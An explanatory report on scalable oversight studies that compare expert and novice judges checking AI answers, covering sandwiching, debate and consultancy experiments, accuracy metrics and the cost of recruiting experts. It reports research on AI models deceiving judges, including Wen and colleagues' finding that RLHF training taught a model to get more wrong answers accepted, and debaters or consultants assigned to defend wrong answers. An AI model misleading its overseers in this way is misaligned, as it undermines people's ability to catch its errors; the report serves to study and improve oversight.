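# Comparing expert and novice judges in studies of AI answer verification

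## What does it mean to split judges into experts and novices?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in medicine, law, mathematics and programming, and some of their answers are wrong. To measure how well people can tell which answers are right, researchers show them a batch of AI answers, ask them to judge each one, and score their judgments. Some studies recruit two groups of judges, experts who know the field of the question and novices who don't. A cardiologist reading an answer about heart failure can compare it with what she already knows, while a history teacher has to rely on the text, anything the system supplied with it, and perhaps a search engine.

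Most of this work belongs to a field called scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the field's problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. A person checking an answer she could not have written faces a small, present-day version of that problem. The easiest version to arrange is probably a novice checking an answer in a specialist's field.

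### The verification task

A verification task has a question, an AI system's answer, a judge who accepts or rejects that answer, and a ground-truth label of right or wrong that the researcher uses to score the judge. The judge is usually a person, though some experiments use a weaker AI model. An expert judge has training or proven skill in the question's field, while a novice has neither but may be an expert in other fields.

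In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed hired contractors grade-school mathematics problems with a model's worked solutions, and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave judges three minutes for a question about a passage of some 5,000 words, with two candidate answers and a model's argument for the one it chose. The mathematics problems came with known answers, but the ground truth for each reading question came from three to five other readers who had no time limit.

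A judge may well know roughly how often the system is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies people checking a model they know is usually but not always right, and its experiments suggest that giving such judges useful help is harder than it sounds. The odds favor accepting each answer, but the judge is useful only for catching the wrong ones.

The judge also sees the answer in a particular output format. The answer may appear alone, as numbered steps, with highlighted evidence, beside a critique in which a model points out possible flaws, or as a debate in which two models argue for opposite verdicts. A developer can change the format without making the judge or the model more knowledgeable, which is why many studies vary the format and keep everything else the same. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested an unusually wide range of formats. They built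 an AI fact-checker that split a sentence from a chatbot's answer into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Because this output had fixed parts, they could show eight groups of judges different selections from it, ranging from search results alone to the full output. A ninth group saw a debate, with one fact-check for the sentence's accuracy and one against it, and a tenth worked without help.

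The way an answer is written can also affect how well judges check it. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only for correctness, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, though they still reached the right result. The contractors became slower and less accurate at checking them.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A judge who accepts every answer without reading it scores 80%. This is the deference baseline, the accuracy a judge would get by accepting everything. A second judge accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so he also scores 80%. The first judge is worthless as a check because she catches no errors, while the second catches most of them but also rejects 16 right answers.

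Write p for the share of answers that are right, a for the rate at which the judge accepts right answers, and r for the rate at which the judge rejects wrong ones. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r.

As models improve, p rises and r has less effect on accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time, a judge who accepts everything scores 95%, while the careful judge, with the same two rates as before, still scores 80%. A study that reports only accuracy would rank the two judges in the wrong order for almost any purpose of oversight.

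Kirchner and colleagues include this distinction in their definition of a checkable answer, which draws on the theory of interactive proofs. Their first condition, completeness, is that a helpful model produces correct solutions and the judge accepts them. The second, soundness, is that the judge rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a model of the same family that is trying to fool the judge. Neither people nor models can be expected to meet these conditions perfectly, so experiments measure how often each is met, using rates much like a and r above. Soundness is more demanding because a judge who reliably catches accidental errors may still accept one that a model has deliberately disguised.

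Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for output that people would rate highly. On the reading task, in the version where the reward imitated people's judgments of that task, correctness barely changed and the judges' approval rose by 6.0 percentage points, which a developer might have seen as mild progress. But the second rate, the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

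An output format can produce a similar effect. On the 280 sentences about which Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was least sure, unaided judges were right 69.3% of the time. Judges who saw search results and quotations reached 73.3%, a statistically significant gain. Judges who saw the quotations, the reasoning and the verdict showed no significant gain, and from that figure alone one might guess that they had ignored the help. They had not. Where the fact-checker's verdict was right, these judges were right 86% of the time, against 71.3% for unaided judges; where the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help at all. (This split goes by whether the helper was right, which is a different thing from whether the original sentence was right, but an average hides the damage in the same way.)

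Even two rates don't measure whether a judge rejected a wrong answer for a good reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight studies score the decision to accept or reject and focus far less on whether the judge found the actual flaw. A judge who rejects a proof because she distrusts its third line, when the error is in the seventh, is still scored as correct.

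### Sandwiching

Scoring the judges requires a ground truth, which must come from a source that can tell right from wrong better than they can. No person could fill that role for the systems that worry oversight researchers most, which would outperform every human specialist. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to practise on this problem before it arrives. Bowman and colleagues turned the idea, then untested, into a defined experimental design they call sandwiching. The researcher picks a task at which the model is already more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert.

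Their example, taken from Cotra, is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician could, along with much outdated or debunked material and many uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training try to get the model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that the model gives consistently and on reasonable-sounding grounds. Once they are satisfied, clinicians assess how well they did.

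The ban on expert help matters because it puts the novices in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system. They have tools and a capable assistant they cannot trust, but no straightforward way to be certain that any decision is correct. The difference is that experts can still check the novices' work at the end. Bowman and colleagues want experts to "catch and learn from our mistakes" before those mistakes have consequences in the outside world. If a method passes this check often enough, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models, they hope to be justified in using it where no expert could check the results.

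That last step is an extrapolation. Novices may be able to learn to spot the errors of a model weaker than the experts, but a stronger model may make different kinds of errors. Still, the alternative is to test oversight methods in settings where nobody would know if they had failed, and such tests would probably teach researchers little.

The full design is laborious. Novices work on the model until they believe it is reliable. Experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision, and the researchers revise the method and start again. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design for their first experiment, in which people answered hard multiple-choice questions with a chat assistant. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the researchers used labels from existing test sets instead of experts.

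Later work has further reduced the role of humans. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) use what they call the "sandwich" protocol to study whether people without software training can steer a model towards a professional specification for a website. People take part in some tests, but in the large-scale runs one language model plays the non-expert user and another scores the outcome.

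Tasks on which experts outperform the model, as the design requires, are also getting harder to find. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models now exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In early 2025, however, Recchia and colleagues still found some combinations of task and dataset on which experts beat the best models they tried.

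### Three jobs for experts

In a sandwiching experiment, experts serve only as a reference for the other two parties. In the wider literature they have three distinct roles, and a reader who sees the word "expert" can easily assume the paper includes a comparison when it does not.

Experts can supply labels. Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts either confirm that a long solution is correct or mark where it goes wrong. Experts finish this labelling before judging begins. They can also set a ceiling, where the researcher uses their accuracy as the upper reference point for novices who get help. Experts can also serve as judges themselves, in which case they receive the same answers in the same output formats as the novices, and the researcher scores them in the same way.

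A study can use experts to provide labels and an accuracy ceiling without testing how experts respond to a format. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, for example, the labels came with the test sets, the expert accuracy figures were estimates published in earlier work, and no expert group used the chat assistant. The results therefore concern only how the assistant affected people without specialist knowledge. Specialists using the same assistant might have gained as much, gained nothing, or abandoned correct answers because of it.

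Jain and colleagues' study has the same gap, although it tests far more formats. Three raters trained in fact-checking rated each sentence, and the majority decided the ground truth. The researchers recruited the judges through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. None of the ten conditions tested the formats on the trained raters.

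The gap may matter, because evidence that helps one reader may not help another. The later rounds of the same study give some reason to think so. By the third round, the Prolific judges had practiced the task, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations that had helped earlier now made no significant difference, and a format that included the fact-checker's verdict and confidence score significantly lowered accuracy. These results suggest that a format's effect depends on how good the judge already is, but they are weak evidence about experts, because practice at a task differs from training in a field and other conditions may have changed between rounds.

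### The four cells

To test that directly, a researcher needs both groups of judges and at least two formats, for example the bare answer as the plain format and the answer with highlighted evidence as the new one. With two formats, the design has four cells. The accuracies here are invented.

| | Plain format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 70% |
| Experts | 90% | 94% |

Comparing 60% with 70% shows whether the new format helps novices, and comparing 90% with 94% shows whether it helps experts. The gap between the groups is 30 points without the new format (60% against 90%) and 24 points with it (70% against 94%). The comparison closest to the idea behind sandwiching is 70% against 90%, which shows how near novices with the new format come to experts without it.

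One further question needs all four numbers. Is the change from 60% to 70% different from the change from 90% to 94%, or in other words, does the format do more for one group than for the other? That difference is the format-by-expertise interaction. (Each cell could also hold two figures in place of one, the rate of accepting right answers and the rate of rejecting wrong ones, and every comparison would then come in two versions.)

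Experts who supply labels don't appear in any of the four cells, but their labels determine which judgments count as correct. An expert ceiling fills the 90% cell, which is for experts without the new format, sometimes with a number from an earlier publication. Filling the 94% cell requires testing experts with the new format. Without that test, nobody can say whether a format that raises novices from 60% to 70% also helps experts, hinders them, or has no effect on them.

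## Who counts as an expert, and who as a novice?

Researchers have drawn the line between experts and novices in very different places. The novices may have no medical degree, be unable to read Python, or be otherwise qualified but not have read the short story that the questions are about. A judge without a medical degree lacks both knowledge and skill, while one who has not read the story lacks only information she could get from an hour of reading. A result about one of these gaps may not hold for the others.

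### Credentials

The most familiar way to separate experts from novices is by a credential in the exact field of the question. The clinicians in Cotra's sandwiching proposal are experts by this standard, as are the radiologists whom some researchers compare with other physicians. People with a credential usually have both factual knowledge and years of practice in applying it. The gap between the groups is realistic, roughly that between a patient and her doctor, but a researcher who finds a difference can't tell whether the knowledge or the practice produced it. The result applies to other members of the profession on similar questions, but perhaps not more widely.

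Novices can have credentials too. The non-experts who attempted the GPQA science questions, for example, were specialists in other sciences. They could read a technical argument and search competently, so they lacked mainly subject knowledge. Such novices are arguably the better model of the long-run problem, in which able and careful people face a system that knows more than they do. But they are a poor model of the public, because a format that helps a physicist check a chemistry answer may rely on habits that most chatbot users never acquired.

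It is unclear how much of their advantage specialists keep outside their field. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, cite work by Searston and Tangen in which fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices at matching fingerprints, but behaved just like novices when matching upside-down faces. Checking a written argument probably draws on more general abilities than matching images does, so a physicist reading chemistry may lose less of her advantage than the fingerprint experts did.

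Some studies have no expert group and treat their judges as novices because the topics are obscure. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes its human judges as non-experts in the relevant domains, but the entry conditions it lists are English as a first language and a 95% approval rate on the recruitment site. The researchers relied on topics that few people follow, such as mirror life, and measured what the judges believed beforehand. Judges in the main debate condition had an initial accuracy of 41.3% when choosing between a true and a false statement, below the 50% expected from guessing. This was partly by design, since the researchers wanted about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Measuring prior accuracy at least checks directly whether the judges are novices.

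### Skill at the task

Checking is a skill that people can acquire without entering the profession that the questions come from. Jain and colleagues' trained raters had this kind of skill, whatever they knew about the subject of each sentence. Researchers can also select for skill directly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people to judge debates between AI models, trained them, and kept 21 after a test phase. They selected judges by how well their verdicts agreed with other judges' and by the quality of their explanations, so they didn't need to consult the correct answers.

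This skill can vary widely even among people with no special knowledge of the material. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at New York University in which the two best judges were right in all 36 of the debates between people that they judged, while the average across all judges was 84%.

Selecting experts by performance ensures that they are good at the task, which a diploma does not guarantee. However, selection and measurement need separate questions. If the experts are the people who scored highest on a set of questions, the finding that experts score higher on those questions is circular and therefore worthless. Results from practised judges apply best to the trained reviewers an AI company might employ, and less well to a member of the public who checks a single answer.

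### Having read the text

Much of the early evidence on debate as an output format comes from experiments in which an "expert" was only someone with access to a story that the judges couldn't read. These experiments tested a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei that a person could supervise a more capable AI system by judging a debate between two copies of it. Researchers needed debaters who could know the answer and judges who couldn't, so they showed the story only to the debaters.

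Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that averaged about 27,700 characters. Two debaters could read the story, and one defended the correct answer while the other defended a wrong one. The judge saw only the question, the two answers, the arguments, and short quotations that the software verified as genuine. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was to be correct and decided whether to continue for a small score penalty. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge questioned one person who had the story and who defended the wrong answer half the time.

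Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Dishonest consultants deceived judges in 40% of cases, often by withholding the decisive passage, which is harder in a debate because the opponent has read the same story. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, debate no longer had an advantage, with judges right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence and was bad at defending wrong answers.

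Nineteen participants took turns as debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with a background in Jewish legal reasoning. The same person could therefore be an expert on one story and a novice on the next. An expert was anyone who had read the text, regardless of education or ability. Because the stories were fiction, outside knowledge was almost useless, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

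Khan and colleagues also hid the story from the judges, but they used language models as the debaters. For the strongest debaters, GPT-4 Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a selection step picked the most persuasive one. Each debate lasted three rounds and again used verified quotations. The judges were either people or language models.

| Judge accuracy in Khan and colleagues | Human judges | Model judges |
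|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

They also found that more persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This was encouraging for debate, since future systems will presumably be more persuasive. The vocabulary was the same as before. Their "expert judge" was a model that could read the story, and it scored 92.5%. They acknowledge that the strong and weak parties in their experiment differed only in access to information.

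A pure information gap suits experiments because the experimenter can create it by withholding the text, remove it by handing the text over, and be fairly confident that the judge didn't already know the answer. But the judge in these experiments could understand every line that a debater quoted. A patient, by contrast, may read a whole trial report and still not know what it implies for her, and a quotation from it won't necessarily help. Khan and colleagues also note that without certified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another story in which the wrong answer was true. The results therefore apply most directly to someone who must decide from excerpts of a long document she could have understood, such as a manager whose two analysts disagree about a contract. Michael and colleagues describe their own notion of an expertise gap as limited.

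### Later tests without a hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, thought that judges and debaters in such research should differ in ability as well as information. They ran nine tasks with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges. On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering alone, though giving the judge the article worked better still. On text tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, including mathematics, logic and science questions, debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over answering alone mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse with the debate than without it.

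Tests on programming and reasoning problems have also had mixed results. Elasky and Nakasako found debate worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model propose an answer and a second, the critic, agree or disagree with it. A weaker model that could see the whole problem acted as judge. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The researchers tested only five pairings and treat this condition as a hypothesis.

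These judges were all models. Carro and colleagues tested human judges on a task with no hidden text and found that their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = .028) but changed little after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain is evidence that debate can correct a mistaken belief as well as supply a missing passage. But 57.6% is only modestly better than guessing between two statements, and far below the 88% that people reached when the debaters could quote a story.

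### Judges who could not program

A group at New York University tried to create a much wider gap by having people with no programming experience judge answers about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that each judge saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. Judges could question either two debating models or a single consultant, and could use a search engine. Unlike judges in studies that hide a story from them, they could see all the relevant text, but the researchers intended that they wouldn't understand it.

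Five non-coders took part in two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies over the same four questions. All five had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues. The first pilot used fairly easy functions and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder functions and Claude 3 Opus.

| Correct judgments | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second pilot | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

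The researchers concluded that the experiment had failed, even though novices seemed to check code very well and did best without a debate. They wanted to study how a dishonest expert can exploit a novice's ignorance, so they needed the consultant to fool the judge fairly often. These consultants were very bad at lying. One function counted the sentences beginning with "I", and the consultant who had to defend the answer 1 for the input "Hello world" resorted to talking about metaphor and abstract logic. The judge noticed that it never gave any solid evidence. At least one judge worked through a computation step by step, which also suggests that a non-programmer could understand some of the easy functions.

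Harder questions caused different problems. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and the debater with the correct answer began to make mistakes of its own. The judges seldom searched, and some searched for the name of a variable from the function without realising that it had no meaning elsewhere. The group dropped the project in this form. It had found a gap in knowledge and skill of the kind that matters for oversight, but no model that could exploit it convincingly. Ten judgments in each condition were also too few to rank the two formats. The results support only the narrower claim that people can sometimes detect a clumsy liar by manner, even on a subject they don't understand.

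### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Ford and Keane had each participant serve as both an expert and a novice in a single sitting. They recruited 96 native English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, and showed them handwritten digits with labels from an image classifier. Half of the items were Arabic numerals, which participants had read since childhood, and half were numerals in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. Before each block, participants saw a standard image of every digit in the set with its name.

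Each block had 21 items, 12 with the right label and 9 with a wrong one. Three similar images from the training data appeared beside each label to explain the classifier's choice. Participants rated how much they agreed that the label was correct, from 1 to 5, and also rated how helpful the explanation was. Ford and Keane counted an agreement rating of 4 or 5 as acceptance and 1 or 2 as rejection.

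| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 77% | 43% |

Since 12 of the 21 labels were correct, these rates give an overall accuracy of about 90% for the familiar script and 70% for the unfamiliar one, compared with 57% for accepting every label (the deference baseline). Accuracy was lower on the unfamiliar script mostly because people caught fewer of the wrong labels. Ninety-six people judging 12 correct labels should produce 1,152 judgments, but the published counts are 1,144 and 1,097, so the percentages probably leave out the neutral ratings. If so, they understate how unsure people were about Kannada.

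The participants could see both the image and the standard form of the digit, but they didn't know how far a handwritten Kannada digit can stray from the standard before it becomes a different digit. They lacked perceptual knowledge rather than a document. The finding is likely to extend to other image-sorting tasks, such as a trainee reading scans, but it is much less certain that it extends to following an argument in prose.

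Ford and Keane also conclude that the explanations did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script. Their design can't establish this, because every item came with an explanation. Without explanations, participants might have caught more or fewer of the wrong Kannada labels.

### Weaker models in the novice's place

Kenton and colleagues used only models as judges, and most of the judges in the other recent tests were models too. Samuel Bowman, who led the first sandwiching experiment, has weighed the arguments for and against using models in place of people. The main argument in favour is speed. An experiment with people usually takes weeks to set up, each item may take a participant tens of minutes, and the researcher has to repeat all of it whenever she changes the method. With a model as the novice, she can try a new version in hours. She can also use any task that some weakened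 model fails, including tasks for which suitable human novices would be hard to find.

An experimenter who uses a model as the novice gets no practice in working with people and doesn't learn how a model's behaviour departs from a person's goals. Bowman worries more that a small and a large version of the same assistant may have no conflict of goals. If the large one is merely more capable, the small one's best strategy is to accept whatever it says, which leaves no oversight to study. The experimenter can add a conflict by telling one debater to defend a wrong answer, but this restricts her to methods with an open adversary. Bowman considered model novices useful for quick trials but gave priority to experiments with people.

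Later results give reasons for caution. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the two kinds of judge ranked the formats the same way, though people scored higher throughout. Carro and colleagues found that the two could disagree. Of the five commercial models they tested without instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly with the debates that helped people, rising from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

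A model that answers 85% of the questions correctly before the debate is hardly a novice, because its training data probably included the relevant facts. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under that instruction was 13%. But a model playing a person with a false belief differs from a person who holds one, and the researchers concede that their instructions to stay in character and to yield to good arguments may have conflicted. The New York University group had foreseen the difficulty when it considered an automated judge for its code questions. Such a judge would have to imitate an intelligent person who knows nothing about programming, even though better models have more programming knowledge.

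Results with weaker models therefore apply primarily to weaker models, which is important if companies use these models to supervise stronger ones. For people, these results are only a source of hypotheses.

### What else differs between the groups

Suppose clinicians catch more wrong medical answers than online workers. The clinicians may also be older, earn more per hour, care more about the subject, and have used chatbots more or less. Any of these could account for part of the difference.

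Pay and motivation vary between the studies described here. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour regardless of score and relied on a leaderboard to motivate them, which may work better on competitive debaters than on most people. Experience with AI is also hard to equalise. The five non-coders had learned from earlier debates how models argue, which may have helped them spot evasions. Even the same amount of experience can affect experts and novices differently. Ford and Keane cite a study by Nourani, King and Ragan in which experts trusted a system less if they saw its errors first, while the order made no difference to novices.

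Novices also differ in what they already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judging claims about COVID-19 were 70.1% accurate after a debate and 60.0% accurate after consultancy. Among those with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Two groups without medical training could therefore react differently to the same format because one held firmer opinions.

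A within-person design like Ford and Keane's removes many of these differences, because the same person is both expert and novice, with the same age, wage and history with AI. The two sets of material can still differ, so Ford and Keane matched the images for similarity to reduce the differences. Order can affect the results too, so they varied which script came first. People may also try less hard with unfamiliar items, but that seems not to have happened here, since participants spent about 15.4 seconds on wrong labels in each script.

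Researchers cannot test the same person both with and without professional knowledge of a subject, so the nearest equivalent is to recruit from two specialties and give everyone questions from both. Cardiologists and oncologists, for example, would each be experts on half of the questions and novices on the other half. If the oncology questions were harder, they would be harder for both groups, so the researcher could separate this difference from the effect of expertise. However, the novices would all be physicians, so their results would be a doubtful guide to what a patient could do with the same answers.

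## How are experts found for questions written to be hard?

A researcher could easily find cardiologists and oncologists for a study, but finding qualified judges is harder when the questions are so difficult that most cardiologists would get them wrong. Easy questions are of little use for studying oversight, because a current model will usually answer them correctly and a novice can look them up. Researchers therefore write questions at the edge of a specialty, but the more specialized the question, the fewer people can tell whether an answer is right. In the extreme case, only the person who wrote the question and a few of her colleagues could check the answer.

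Even experts in the same field may know different things. A biochemist who studies protein folding and one who studies lipid membranes could hold the same degree and still fail each other's questions. GPQA ran into this problem when it had specialists answer science questions written by others in their own field. The first specialist to check a question on quantum computing agreed with the writer's answer and praised the question. The second noticed that it gave a quantum state a kind of mathematical description that only a quantum channel can have. The only round of revision was already over, so the wording stayed. One of the formulas was also wrong, although a physicist who contacted the GPQA team after the release could still tell which answer they meant.

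### The price of a GPQA question

David Rein, who led the work on GPQA, says it cost about $120,000 to produce, excluding his own salary. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average.

| Work on one question | People | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Checks by experts in the field | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Attempts by novices | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| All work | 6 | | 120 |

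Two hours at just under $100 an hour comes to nearly $200 a question, so $120,000 buys about 600 questions. The actual times differed somewhat. Novices, for example, averaged more than 35 minutes a question, which Rein attributes to their interest and to large bonuses for correct answers.

Half of the two hours in this breakdown went to the novices, scientists from other fields. The makers needed them to show that a question was hard. If able people with time and a financial incentive still got it wrong, it probably required specialist knowledge. Checking whether the answer was right took the two experts only 15 minutes each, or about $50 worth of work. Researchers who cared most about reliable labels would spend more on that step, and Rein notes that giving experts much more time per question could push the total cost into the high six or even seven figures.

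The Diamond subset, which most developers use to test their models, has only 198 questions. For each of them, either both expert checkers agreed with the writer, or one agreed and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. Dividing the whole budget by 198 gives about $600 per question. (This is a little unfair to GPQA, because the remaining questions have uses too.)

Pay alone is not enough to recruit experts. According to Rein, the people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income, so a project has to rely on their wish to contribute to AI evaluation. The experts who take part may therefore be unusually interested in AI, which could matter when they later judge AI answers.

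### Staffing FindTheFlaws

Recchia and colleagues had to find experts in several fields for *FindTheFlaws*, their collection of long solutions with expert-marked errors. How they chose them varied a good deal by field.

| Material | Who checked it |
|---|---|
| Science questions from GPQA Diamond | 20 validators, 17 of them with a PhD in a relevant field |
| Contract law and evidence law | Three licensed US attorneys for each field |
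| Lojban grammar | The chair of the language's definition committee and a four-year member of its community |
| Surgery | A surgical resident eligible for a US license and a UK general practitioner |
| US medical exam questions | A medical resident with a UK qualification and one of nine other doctors, mostly UK-based |
| Python programs | Two programmers for each program |
| Mathematics and related subjects | The researchers themselves, using solutions that experts had already written |

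The science validators had an advantage because GPQA already supplied an answer and an explanation for each question. A model rewrote the explanation as numbered steps, and the validator decided whether the steps were sound. If a validator reported too little expertise for a question, the researchers gave it to another. Of the 191 questions they kept, validators saw no problem with the rewritten solution in 143 cases and revised or replaced it in 45. In the other three, they would say only that the rewriting had added no new errors, so no one on the project vouched for the correctness of those solutions, even though the validators were well qualified and questions could be reassigned.

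The same validators also prepared wrong solutions, which probably took more skill than checking right ones. Recchia and colleagues wanted errors that could fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the web. Each solution also needed a clear first error that other experts would place at the same step. A model wrote the drafts, and the validators modified 165 and accepted 33 unchanged.

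In law, the researchers used a lot of professional time on very few questions. Each attorney reviewed 20 model-written arguments on five questions, going sentence by sentence through about 250 sentences in all. Reviewers often consulted the internet, and some asked colleagues for a second opinion. The two Lojban reviewers covered 48 questions between them.

One reviewer of the Lojban questions, the committee chair, was exceptionally well qualified, with extensive experience of the language going back to 2009 and its longest translated text to their name. The other reviewer argued that 18 questions had no correct option because of a disputed grammatical rule. The Lojban community is divided on that rule, and in such a small field, the person best qualified to settle the dispute may already have taken a side.

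The medical questions had the poorest match between experts and material. They came from a US exam, but most of the doctors had trained under UK practice standards. Recchia and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why neither doctor chose the official answer on 97 of 319 questions. Lack of effort does not explain the result, since the doctors could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, about twice the time given for an expert check in Rein's breakdown. At that pace, two doctors answering all 319 questions would need roughly 300 hours in total. A UK general practitioner also gave the second opinion on the surgery questions, working outside both their specialty and their national system.

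The researchers did not need to recruit experts for the mathematics set. They took 187 questions that already had expert-written solutions, had a model plant an error in each solution, reviewed the results by hand, and kept 95. This was much cheaper, but it is possible only where experts have already written solutions, and some of the original solutions had mistakes or too little detail to verify.

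### Checking that an expert is one

A credential is the easiest evidence of expertise to collect, but a degree requirement can be broad or narrow. *M2-Verify* (2026), a benchmark on whether scientific claims are consistent with their evidence, recruited 92 "domain experts" through Prolific's filters at an average of $14 an hour. Anyone with a graduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics could judge the general science claims, so a civil engineer could count as an expert on cell biology. This may be good enough if the judge only has to compare a claim with the evidence beside it, but it would not be for GPQA, which paid about seven times as much.

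*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the outcomes of experiments, describes a closer match between experts and questions. Its researchers assigned each participant to subfields that fitted their own area, so that a low score would not simply reflect a biologist answering physics questions. Of these participants, 74.4% had doctorates, a smaller share than among Recchia and colleagues' science validators. For narrow questions, a master's graduate who has worked on the exact topic may be a better choice than a professor who hasn't.

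Researchers can also pay experts to prepare, which reduces the risk that a specialist fails because she hasn't read the right papers. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with people at planning research experiments, describes 24 participants who already had research experience directly related to their tasks. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only the outline of the problem they would be given. At least two people attempted each task, and the better result became the expert baseline. At GPQA's rate of pay, the preparation alone would cost $400 to $1,600 a person.

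#### Tests before and during the work

A researcher can test candidates on qualifying questions with known answers and hire those who do well. This can show that a candidate's knowledge is out of date even if they have a relevant degree. For very narrow subjects, however, the qualifying questions must be as narrow as the study's own, and a specialist has to write and check them. When only a few people understand a topic well, having some of them test the others is a poor use of so few experts.

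Commercial recruiters usually test more generally. *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Mint, reports that Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, has an AI system interview applicants by video and asks a small percentage of them to share their screens. An interview like this might establish that an applicant is a chemist, but it is less likely to establish that she can judge an answer about a particular class of catalysts.

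In the programming task, Recchia and colleagues required annotators who called a program correct to supply four test cases that it passed, and those who called it wrong to supply one that it failed. Surge AI, a company that provides annotators, recruited two programmers for each item. A university lecturer with a PhD in computer science decided the 32 problems on which the programmers disagreed with each other or with the researchers' original label. The test cases work as a check on annotators because anyone can run a program and see the result, whereas a doctor who rejects a diagnosis cannot prove it wrong as quickly.

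#### Agreement with a key or with colleagues

Once experts have answered some questions, a researcher can compare their answers with an answer key. The doctors in the pool of nine agreed with the medical exam key on 50.7% to 58.8% of questions, well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. These scores shouldn't be used to rank the doctors, because some answered only about 35 questions, so a single answer could change a score by almost three percentage points. A disagreement might also come from an error in the key.

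The score can also depend on what the researcher tells the expert. The medical resident, who answered every question, agreed with the key on 45.6% of the first 149. Before the remaining 170, the researchers told the doctors that the model got only 20% of such questions right according to the key. The resident's agreement then rose to 57.6%, while the other doctors' agreement barely changed (53.7% before and 54.1% after). The two batches had different questions, so the warning may not explain the whole increase. A researcher who required 50% agreement would have excluded the resident based on the first batch but not the second.

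When there is no answer key for individual sentences, researchers can select experts by how well they agree with their peers. In each legal field, Recchia and colleagues chose as primary reviewer the attorney whose annotations correlated best with those of the other two. This should exclude someone who is careless or confused. But it also counts against an attorney who alone notices a subtle error, even though researchers would want such an attorney for questions written to be hard.

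#### Asking the expert, or fitting the questions to her

The science validators who declined questions were reporting the limits of their own knowledge. Researchers can collect this information with almost no extra effort, and unlike a diploma, it applies to the exact question. But it depends on experts recognizing what they don't know, and contractors who lose paid work by declining a question have a reason not to admit it.

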